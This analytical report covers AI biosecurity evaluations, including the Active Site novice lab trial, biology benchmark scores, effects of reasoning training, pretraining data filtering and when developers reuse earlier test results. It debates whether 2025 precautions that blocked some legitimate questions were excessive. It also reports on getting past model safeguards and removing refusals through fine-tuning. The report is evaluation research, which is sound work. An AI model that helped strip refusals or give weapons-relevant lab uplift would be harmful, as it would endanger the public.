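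In most of the tests with available results, a model working alone did better than a novice using one. On molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices using models. The novices evidently rejected some of the models' correct answers or failed to elicit them. The participants were also overconfident. When those using models said they were completely certain, their answers were about 45% accurate.

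The study's main weakness is that nobody had to carry out an experiment. Participants also knew which condition they were in, and the written results came from only ten people. About 90% of those with models reported no trouble getting past safeguards, but they were asking about test questions, many of which resemble ordinary laboratory problems, so this is weak evidence of how the models would respond to an openly dangerous request.

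The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a similar benefit for writing protocols. The odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times higher for non-experts who used leading models than for a group that had only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

The institute did not report the models' names, the number of participants or the success rates. Without the success rates, the practical gain is unclear, because an odds ratio of 4.7 could mean a rise from 10% to 34% or from 50% to 82%. The institute tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory and found that they could work, but it did not report that novices had carried out their own protocols.

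Human experts scored 44% on the institute's biology troubleshooting questions. The best models scored almost 90% higher, which implies a score of a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions about photographs of the kinds of problem a beginner meets in the laboratory. Other models marked the written answers, and the institute said it was still checking how reliable that marking was.

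The institute added that, in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers and no results for people without a model. The link between use and success might only mean that determined people both ask the model more questions and do better experiments.

### Small and uncertain gains at the bench

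In December 2025, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, OpenAI's partner for laboratory evaluations, published a pilot study of o1, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025). They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked each to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a task that took about three days.

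Three of the five people with o1 and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group had succeeded. The paper's figures for the internet-only group are inconsistent and imply a total of either two or three.

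Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the study did not show what beginners could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote that the results were consistent with a benefit from the model, but that there were too few to measure it. They observed that o1's long answers sometimes slowed people down. An earlier version of ChatGPT with audio and video had repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

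*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial 15 times as large. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The funders, who had no authority over the design, included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

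Active Site randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet without AI (76 people) or the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI (77 people). The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. They ran without safety classifiers. Most participants were undergraduates, about four in five studied science or engineering, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. This made them similar to the novices in the companies' thresholds.

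Each person had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they modelled the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The table gives the success rates, with additional figures from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

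| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group and four in the model group did. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial was consistent with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

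Results on the individual tasks showed some signs of a benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, did better on four of the five tasks, and reached more of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses much more of the data than a comparison of five people with four, but they decided on it after seeing the results. AI probably gave a modest benefit, but it may have given none.

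The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because the work was too hard for both groups. The designers had expected about 19% of people to finish without models and 40% with them. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results partly support each side on the importance of laboratory experience. More than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. This fits Jia and colleagues' view that people can pick up basic skills quickly. But fewer than one in five people, with or without AI, completed either of the other core tasks.

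The trial also left out much of what an attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or link the tasks into one project, and the DNA work was simpler than usual. These differences made the trial easier than a real attack, but participants also had only eight weeks and could not study at home, which made it harder. A determined attacker could keep going for much longer.

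### Why the gains did not carry over

Models can't do the physical work, which explains why few people finished but not why the models made so little difference in the laboratory. Suppose 10% of beginners can make a correct plan with the internet and 40% can with a model, and that half of those with a correct plan can do the physical work. The share who succeed would rise from 5% to 20%, which is still a fourfold increase. Lack of manual skill would reduce that ratio only if the people who needed a model to plan were also worse at the physical work.

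Hong and colleagues' results make a fourfold benefit unlikely, so much of the models' advantage must have disappeared before or during the planning. There are two good explanations for this.

One possible explanation is that people without models had time to catch up. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models gave no benefit on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. In the laboratory, eight weeks with a search engine may have reduced the advantage of having a model in a similar way. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as people without models.

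The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND studied the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on a step in the DNA task that required no manual skill, which was choosing the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them.

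Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The remaining 29 of the 60 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

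Those 12 were 16% of everyone with a model but 41% of the 29 people with a workable plan. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore attributed part of the low success rate to the models' mistakes. The 41% may overstate the success rate that better advice would produce, since people who spotted the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Experts who tried ChatGPT agent in 2025 had worried about the same problem. A high test score can also overstate how much a model would help a novice, because experts write the test questions and supply the relevant facts in the correct terms, while a novice has to notice which facts matter before asking.

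Some help is also hard to give in writing. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique than to follow a description of it. Models can interpret photographs, but 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph. Over the eight weeks, participants with access came to think that models helped less, while those without it became more convinced that models would have helped.

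Participants who used the models most were not clearly better at growing cells, whereas in AISI's own studies heavier users did better. Neither finding comes from randomly assigning people to use a model more or less, so it remains unclear whether using the models more helps. Training people to write better requests and check the answers might matter more than the number of requests.

### Why trials arrive late

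A company can run a question set on a new model in a few days. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, including designing the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session and one day after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Los Alamos study appeared a year after the full release of o1, when OpenAI had already released GPT-5.

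Money is not the main obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and adding another model costs little once the participants are there. METR's author thought the shortage was of people who could organise such work.

The same author proposed at least two large trials a year, each covering several models, while companies continued to use quick tests for individual releases. If a trial showed that the quick tests had understated the risk, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it still controlled, but not on one whose weights people had already downloaded.

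A series of trials would also let researchers estimate how much a given rise in test scores changes a novice's chance of success. Scores have risen a great deal since mid-2025, but there is only one large laboratory result, which isn't enough to estimate the effect.

### Was the precaution of 2025 excessive?

The Active Site trial is the closest available test of the decisions to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 and treat GPT-5 as High, because participants could use both models. The published list of models does not include ChatGPT agent. The internet group had no AI, so it was close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's framework.

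The upper end of the trial's interval was 2.62, just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for an acceptable benefit. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's limit covered the whole process of acquiring a weapon and Active Site tested several companies' models together. But if this result had been available in May 2025, it would have given Anthropic a better argument for leaving Opus 4 at ASL-2 than anything in the system card.

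The result does not show that the models were harmless. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a 2.62-fold increase would mean that about 17% succeed with it. The companies' thresholds give no figure for deciding whether that increase is too large.

People did not expect the result either. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median forecast was that 12% of beginners would succeed without models and 27% with them. The skilled forecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, and greatly overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI.

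A company that shared the median view in 2025 would have expected its models to more than double a novice's chance of success. Given that expectation, the precaution was reasonable, even though it blocked some legitimate questions. METR's author also recommended developing safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Later evidence suggests that the mid-2025 models were probably less useful to novices than the companies feared, which makes the decision look cautious in hindsight.

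The trial is much less reassuring about the models of late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back and handled badly written questions better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes another analysis in which current models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models, working alone, did about as well on SecureBio's virology test as teams of leading virologists.

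Newer models still make mistakes in planning. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of complete plans for DNA work, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 30.6%. It rarely lacked basic knowledge but often missed a check that an experienced biologist would make automatically. Given ten attempts at each of 50 protocols, it produced a working answer for 36, but a novice would not know which attempt to trust. These tasks were more demanding than the simplified DNA work in the Active Site trial, so the low score does not mean that a novice would fail there.

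Better advice could therefore produce a larger benefit in a new trial, or the physical work could still stop most people. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. Until someone runs such a trial, the ratings of these models depend on the kind of test that led most forecasters to overestimate the benefit in 2025.

After learning the Active Site results, the forecasters expected only 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues also asked them to suppose that a repeat found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. Under that assumption, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a large outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

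## How much of the rise is due to reasoning training?

One explanation for the rise in biology scores is that training models to reason about subjects such as mathematics and programming also made them better at hazardous biology, although nobody had trained them for it. If so, a company could make a model more dangerous without meaning to, and might find out only by testing it.

This explanation claims both that reasoning training raised the scores and that the training did not target biology. Either claim could be true without the other. Reasoning training might have raised the scores because it included biology problems, or the scores might have risen for other reasons, such as larger models and access to the web.

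The evidence that reasoning training raised scores is strongest for finding faults in laboratory protocols. On some other tests, a larger model without reasoning training did nearly as well as o1. The claim that nobody trained the models for biology rests mostly on the fact that developers have not reported doing so.

To measure the effect of reasoning training directly, a developer would give it to one copy of a pretrained model, give another copy ordinary chatbot training, and run both on the same tests with the same software. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly compared finished products, which differ in several ways.

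### GPT-4o, o1 and o1-mini

o1 beat GPT-4o by 18 points on SecureBio's virology questions, by at least 13 on BioLP-Bench and by 8 on the written version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI ran the same tests on both models, and only o1 had reasoning training. But the company did not say whether it had built o1 from the same pretrained model as GPT-4o. If it had not, some of the gain could come from what o1 read in pretraining.

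o1 could certainly recall more facts. On SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions on many subjects, OpenAI reported 47% for o1 and 38% for GPT-4o. Extra thinking may help a model retrieve something it has half learned, or o1 may have learned more to begin with.

The smaller o1-mini is better evidence of the effect of reasoning training because it had much less factual knowledge than GPT-4o, scoring only 7% on SimpleQA. Yet on questions about biological threats, biologists preferred o1-mini's answers to those of human experts for accuracy 67% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4o's answers. Greater factual knowledge is unlikely to explain that result, and reasoning training is the obvious alternative.

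This is some of the best evidence from the o1 release that reasoning training improved answers about biological threats, but it has limits. SimpleQA is not a biology test, so o1-mini's score may understate its knowledge of biology. The biologists also judged the answers only by reading them.

### A larger model without reasoning training

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two ways to improve models. One is to train them to reason, as OpenAI had done with o1, and the other is to expand pretraining, which improves their knowledge of the world. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 by expanding pretraining, then applying the kind of training it had used for GPT-4o.

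The model therefore gives some idea of how far biology scores could rise without reasoning training. In the table, the GPT-4o figures and o1's ProtocolQA score come from differences OpenAI reported between models.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 41% | 56% | 59% | Average 40% |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers | 20% | 29% | 33–34% | Average 38.4% |
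| ProtocolQA, written answers | 16% | 18% | 24% | Median 42% |

GPT-4.5 gained 15 points in virology, compared with 18 for o1. It made about two-thirds of o1's gain on BioLP-Bench, but only a quarter of o1's gain on ProtocolQA. On the biology questions in WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, it scored 85%, one point below o1. It scored 72% on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the same as deep research had scored with web access.

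The six-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o1 on ProtocolQA amounts to six or seven of the test's 108 questions, so it could easily be smaller or larger on a different set of questions.

GPT-4.5 did worse on the long written questions about creating a biological threat. Without refusal training, it scored 25%, 28%, 59%, 0% and 19% at the five stages. Similar versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI did not explain the 0% score, which might be due to a formatting problem or a remaining refusal rather than a complete lack of relevant knowledge.

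These results show that much of the improvement, at least in virology, did not require reasoning training. OpenAI's virology scores would probably have risen by early 2025 even if it had never developed reasoning models. Reasoning training may still have had a large effect on o1, since o1 and GPT-4.5 may have reached similar scores in different ways.

OpenAI would probably have raised its models' risk rating for chemical and biological threats from Low to Medium even without reasoning training, although a reasoning model was the first to be rated Medium. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, also received a Medium rating, and OpenAI gave the same main reason as for o1.

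Reasoning training seems to have mattered much more in software than in virology. GPT-4.5 solved 38% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, about 30 points less than deep research. In virology, it scored 56%, compared with 55% for the released version of deep research and 62% for a version without refusal training. This fits what is known about the training, since a computer can check a program far more easily than an experiment. It also suggests that a model's progress in programming is a poor measure of how much reasoning training has improved its performance in biology.

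GPT-4.5 is an imperfect comparison. OpenAI had developed techniques for training large models on data derived from smaller ones, and did not name the smaller models. If they included a reasoning model, GPT-4.5 could have indirectly learned some of that model's behavior. OpenAI also removed a narrow set of weapons-related data from pretraining, which may have lowered some of GPT-4.5's scores.

The comparison with o3 is rougher because OpenAI gave few exact scores for it. The best version of o3 scored 43% on ProtocolQA, more than twice GPT-4.5's score, but it could browse the web, and OpenAI later lowered the figure because of contamination. The difference is too large to dismiss, but these scores are not enough to determine how much of it came from reasoning training.

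### The effect of more thinking

Users can turn Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, which allows a comparison within a single model. The weights are the same in both modes, so model size or stored knowledge cannot explain a difference in score.

Anthropic varied how long the model thought on four sets of questions from LAB-Bench, and only the ProtocolQA score improved with more thinking. The extra thinking did not help the model interpret scientific figures, work with DNA and protein sequences or plan cloning experiments, and it often did not improve the model's answers to questions about biological weapons.

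The lack of improvement on cloning is surprising, because those questions involve planning several steps. Anthropic did not give the model search or biology software for these tests. A scientist without such software would also struggle with long sequences, however much time they had.

Reasoning training could also have improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers with extended thinking turned off, in which case comparing the two modes understates the training's effect. Another check is to compare the model with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no extended thinking mode. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's virology test and the weapons questions, and people who used them in Anthropic's planning trials did about equally well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only slightly better on the LAB-Bench sets.

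OpenAI's biology results changed a lot with its first reasoning model, o1, while Anthropic's changed little with its own first reasoning model. The choice of baseline may explain much of this difference. OpenAI compared o1 mainly with GPT-4o, but in the US AI Safety Institute's tests, o1 was roughly level with the best of a group of models that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Using more computing power to answer a question does not always help either. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, answer each tacit knowledge question several times and took its most common answer, but its score did not improve. If a model lacks a fact or has learned it wrongly, repeated attempts may only produce the same mistake.

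*PhageBench* (2026), a test of how well models interpret the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, gave more favourable results. Most models did better when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly, but some did worse on particular tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, did worse at predicting which bacteria a virus infects. The results show that working step by step can help with biological data and can also lead a model away from a correct first answer, though writing out a chain of thought is not the same as reasoning training.

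### Model size and web access

Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both had reasoning training, but Opus 4 helped people much more in Anthropic's planning trial (a ratio of 2.53, compared with 1.70 for Sonnet 4).

Opus 4's larger size is one likely reason. It may also have had more reasoning training, or training on different problems. "Reasoning training" can mean anything from a short extra stage to a large part of a model's development, so two "reasoning models" may have little in common.

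The two models scored similarly on tests of knowledge. Both answered 17 of the 33 weapons questions better than experts. On a set of questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, Anthropic reported average scores of 45% for Opus 4, 37% for Sonnet 4 and 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each plus or minus 8 to 10 points. Opus 4 did better mostly on long tasks, especially designing genetic sequences. A larger model may be better at using what it knows over many steps, even if it knows little more than a smaller one.

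OpenAI tested the effect of web access by keeping the model fixed and changing its tools. Browsing raised o3's score on tacit knowledge by seven points but did not change the smaller o4-mini's, even though o4-mini knew less and had more to gain from looking things up. It scored 20% on SimpleQA, compared with 49% for o3. Perhaps a model needs some knowledge of a subject to search for the right thing and recognise a useful result.

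The seven points came from access to the web, but reasoning training may have contributed to them. OpenAI's o3 can search while reasoning, read what it finds and decide what to look for next. A model without such training might have gained less from the same browser. Browsing and reasoning probably reinforce each other, so there may be no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

Both companies also applied stricter protections only after they had released their first reasoning models, so introducing reasoning training was not enough on its own to prompt either decision. Anthropic kept its first reasoning model at ASL-2 and moved to ASL-3 with a more capable one. OpenAI rated o1 Medium and first treated a product as High when it combined an o3-type model with better tools for browsing and computer use.

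With GPT-5, OpenAI applied its High safeguards only to the slower reasoning model. It later rated GPT-5.5 Instant High, so quick answers no longer indicated that a model fell below the threshold.

### Comparisons across many models

Studies of many models depend less on the history of one product. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gave each model a capability score based on general tests and LAB-Bench results other than ProtocolQA. It then compared that score with the model's error rate on ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench. Among models with similar capability scores, those with reasoning often made fewer errors on the protocol questions than standard versions.

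This evidence is useful because it partly separates reasoning from general ability. If reasoning models were simply better at everything, they should have had higher capability scores but no particular advantage on protocols over models with the same scores. The comparison is imperfect because two models can have the same average score and very different strengths. The pattern also often held, but not in every case.

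ProtocolQA stands out in three comparisons. It was the test on which GPT-4.5 gained least relative to o1, the only LAB-Bench set on which longer thinking helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one of the two tests on which reasoning models outperformed others of similar ability. Reasoning may help more here than on questions about obscure facts because each ProtocolQA question supplies the procedure and describes the bad result. The model already has much of what it needs and must work out which step would cause that result.

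Reasoning models' advantage in this skill is relevant to novices, who need someone to tell them why an experiment failed. But reasoning training seems to have helped most on the protocol tests, where the models of early 2025 still performed poorly and remained furthest below human experts.

*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, comes closer to an experiment because it compared ordinary and reasoning versions from the same families of models. The reasoning versions usually did better, but in the Ministral family they did worse on almost every set of questions, sometimes by a wide margin. The study could not establish whether these models had forgotten things during the extra training, had too little of it or had some other problem.

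Comparing models from the same family removes many differences in pretraining, but the two versions may still differ in ways other than reasoning. Medical questions also only partly resemble biology tests. The results make it plausible that reasoning training improves scientific answers in general, but the Ministral models show that it does not always do so.

General biological skill may matter more for some hazards than reasoning or refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested whether 32 language models would produce potentially hazardous biological sequences. Models that were better at generating valid sequences also produced more hazardous ones, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was just as strong after adjusting for how often each model refused.

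Refusal rate alone showed almost no relationship with hazardous output across the 32 models. The five that refused more than 90% of requests produced very little hazardous material. Among the other 27, models that refused more often tended to produce more of it, apparently because they were also more capable.

Some of the correlation may follow from the way the study measured risk. A sequence that makes no biological sense is unlikely to be hazardous, so a model must be able to produce valid sequences before it can produce hazardous ones. The study measured biological ability, not reasoning or general intelligence. It supports the view that hazardous and ordinary biology are hard to separate, but it cannot show which training gave the models either ability.

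### What developers have disclosed about training

If the claim that nobody trained for these results means that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic rewarded ordinary models for planning biological weapons, it is very likely true. Both trained their released models to refuse such requests, and OpenAI removed some weapons-related material from its pretraining data.

Most of the tests are not about weapons. ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench cover ordinary laboratory work, and Wallace and colleagues described most of OpenAI's biology tests as harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. If a company trained a model on ordinary biology problems to make it useful to scientists, its scores on these tests would rise directly, and the resulting risk would be expected.

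Developers have published too little to show whether this happened. OpenAI said it pretrained o1 on public data, including scientific literature and "reasoning data", and on paywalled content, specialised archives and other "domain-specific datasets" from partners. It did not say which subjects it used in the reinforcement learning that followed.

The company gave even less detail for o3. It listed public internet data, material from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provided or produced. Anthropic's list for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was similar, with data from contractors and labelling services and data Anthropic generated itself. Neither list shows whether the models practised biology problems during reasoning training.

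Two remarks suggest that the training was broader than mathematics and programming. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI called its reasoning models "STEM-focused", a term that includes science. Wallace and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss had gone through "extensive RL [reinforcement learning] training on broad coverage data" before they began their biology experiment. These remarks don't prove that the training included biology, but they make it risky to assume that it didn't.

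Biology would not have been especially difficult to include in reasoning training either. A computer can easily mark multiple-choice questions, and a second model could grade open-ended answers about a failed experiment. OpenAI used a model to grade answers in other subjects when it trained deep research.

DeepSeek's R1 provides the best hint that skills from other subjects can transfer to biology. DeepSeek reported that R1's reasoning training relied heavily on mathematics and programming, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found R1 among the stronger models on protocol questions. One would expect this result if general problem-solving practice improved troubleshooting in biology. But the reasoning training may have included other subjects, and R1 had also learned a great deal of biology in pretraining.

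The claim that reasoning training included no biology is therefore an inference. It is weaker for recent models, because OpenAI had released a model specifically for the life sciences by late 2026. A developer could settle the question by publishing the share of its reinforcement learning problems that came from biology, without revealing the problems themselves.

### What happened when OpenAI trained for biology

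Wallace and colleagues tested how much deliberate training could increase gpt-oss's dangerous biological ability. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, and gave the model further reinforcement learning aimed at biology. OpenAI did not release the resulting model.

The model's scores rose substantially on several tests, but most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. It scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, lower on OpenAI's other biology tests, and about the same on SecureBio's. Although the researchers had made a particular effort to improve its ability to find faults in protocols, it still did this worse than human experts.

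According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the version of gpt-oss given targeted training had not reached the High threshold. That training used some of the best methods available, but it did not lift gpt-oss above o3, a model with no publicly known training of this kind.

There are at least two possible reasons why the extra biology training added little. General training may already have given gpt-oss most of the biological ability that a model of its size could have, which would support the idea that reasoning skills carry over from other subjects. Or the "broad coverage" training may already have included biology. OpenAI did not publish the contents of the earlier training, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

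The extra training may also have been too limited. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their data was fairly small and did not cover every relevant skill. They thought many harmful capabilities came from "synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning". If so, a model might gain more from further pretraining than from practice at solving problems. Their view is close to the opposite of the claim that reasoning training was the main cause.

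The same paper includes a rough test of how much the amount of biology in pretraining matters. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, which scored about the same as gpt-oss on general tests. After the researchers removed refusals from both models, their biology scores were also similar, so the cut had no clear effect.

That result fits the idea that biology scores largely follow general ability. But the two models may have differed in other ways that hid the effect of the missing data. Half of a very large collection is also still large, and important facts tend to appear in it many times.

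### Removing hazardous text before training

In a more drastic experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all the relevant text from the training data. For their paper *Deep Ignorance*, they trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). One model learned from the full collection of text. For others, they first filtered out documents that seemed related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% of those in a shorter final stage.

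This design is much closer to a controlled experiment than a comparison of commercial products is. The models had the same structure and learned from the same amount of text, so the filtering was the main difference between them.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test. Someone who always chose the longest of the four answers would score 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and prepared a version in which the model never saw the options together. Part of the 83% to 90% that OpenAI reported on WMDP may likewise reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge.

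On the version without visible options, the filtered models did no better than chance, although their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning showed no clear decline. This kind of factual knowledge therefore depended heavily on the training data, and general ability did not make up for what was missing from it.

This is compatible with OpenAI's finding about halving the data. A model can learn a fact from half as many documents, but not if every document containing it is removed. The tests also differed. WMDP mostly measures knowledge, whereas several of OpenAI's tests require troubleshooting.

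The filtered models could also still answer questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with a web browser might therefore recover much of what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that a person with the same search tool could find the information too, so the model might add little. That argument is less reassuring for a model such as ChatGPT agent, whose main strength was combining sources that a novice might not find or understand.

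Later work suggests that filtering lowers performance on the excluded subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Rathi and Radford that found this pattern in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. If larger models could easily work out the missing material from general principles, the effect should have shrunk with size. Undoing the filtering also took far more computation than undoing other safeguards.

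These were small models by commercial standards, and a larger one might make better use of scattered clues. Filtering for biological safety has also gone furthest in models of DNA and proteins. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's developers excluded many viral proteins. Neither model learns mainly from written explanations, so these results may not carry over to a chatbot.

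O'Brien and colleagues' models had no reasoning training, and gpt-oss already had it before OpenAI's biology experiment began, so neither study can show whether reasoning training helps a model make up for missing knowledge. Researchers could test this better by giving filtered and unfiltered models the same reasoning training, limited to mathematics and programming, and then comparing their biology scores. If both improved at finding faults in harmless protocols, that would be strong evidence that the skill had transferred from other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so researchers outside the large companies could try a small version of this test.

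## When earlier test results can be reused for an updated model

Developers keep changing their models after testing them. Suppose a company finds that a model can't help a novice build a weapon, then trains a new version to write better code. It has to decide whether the finding still holds. It can't assume that the new version is no better at biology, because nobody has established how far skills learned in programming or mathematics carry over to it.

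A developer that updates a model to improve its coding could repeat all its earlier tests, but a full assessment takes a long time. For example, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in the first half of 2026 included expert red teaming and two uplift trials as well as automated tests. Testing only the model's coding skills would be much quicker, but could miss a change in its biology skills.

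According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A developer that retested only after major training runs could therefore miss important gains in capability.

### Reusing o1's results

In December 2024, OpenAI ran o1's biology tests on what it called a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training had finished, and released a later version. The company had trained the later version further to follow instructions and format its answers better. It described these changes as incremental, noted that the base model was the same, and decided that the earlier results still applied.

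OpenAI ran its refusal and jailbreak tests on the released version, and reused results from the earlier version for external red teaming and tests of dangerous capabilities. This was sensible because a little training late in development can change what a model refuses without teaching it much biology. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals changed sharply between two test versions in 2026.

However, an unchanged base model is weak evidence on its own that earlier test results still apply. Reasoning training also comes after pretraining, so a company could truthfully say the base model is unchanged after a much larger update. Better instruction-following can also raise test scores if the earlier version lost marks by misreading questions.

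The results for o1-preview were another reason for caution about reusing earlier results. Its final version scored about eight points higher than a near-final one on the multiple-choice form of ProtocolQA. With 108 questions, that gap could reflect chance or a real improvement. OpenAI published no such comparison for o1, so readers had to trust its description of the changes.

Two months later, Anthropic had better grounds for reusing the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's planning trials, because it checked them against the final version's automated test scores. OpenAI could have done the same with its question sets with little effort.

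### Anthropic's triggers for a new assessment

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to monitor improvements in fine-tuning and tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of later changes, quotes the original rule.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of making the tests more thorough. The critique called the new rule weaker and argued for a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. Anthropic's reason was good, since frequent tests are of little use if they are poor, but a longer interval also gives small capability gains more time to build up.

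Anthropic's policy in force from May 2025 kept the fourfold and six-month triggers, both measured from the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. If a new model met neither trigger, "no further testing is necessary", although the official in charge of the policy could still order an assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later fell short of both triggers.

Anthropic defined an increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model and planned to track it during pretraining. Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so gains from it might have counted only towards the six-month limit. Anthropic measured those gains in calendar time because it had no better measure, but a month of intensive reasoning training could change a model more than six months of minor fixes.

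Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. In its *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company concluded that the model met neither condition relative to Opus 4 and needed no new assessment. The company still ran automated tests to follow the model's progress and check its own assumptions about safety.

Anthropic also made a quick check of the model's behaviour in 1,160 simulated conversations. Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. This improvement was in compliance rather than capability, but it shows that an "incremental" update can noticeably change behaviour that matters for safety.

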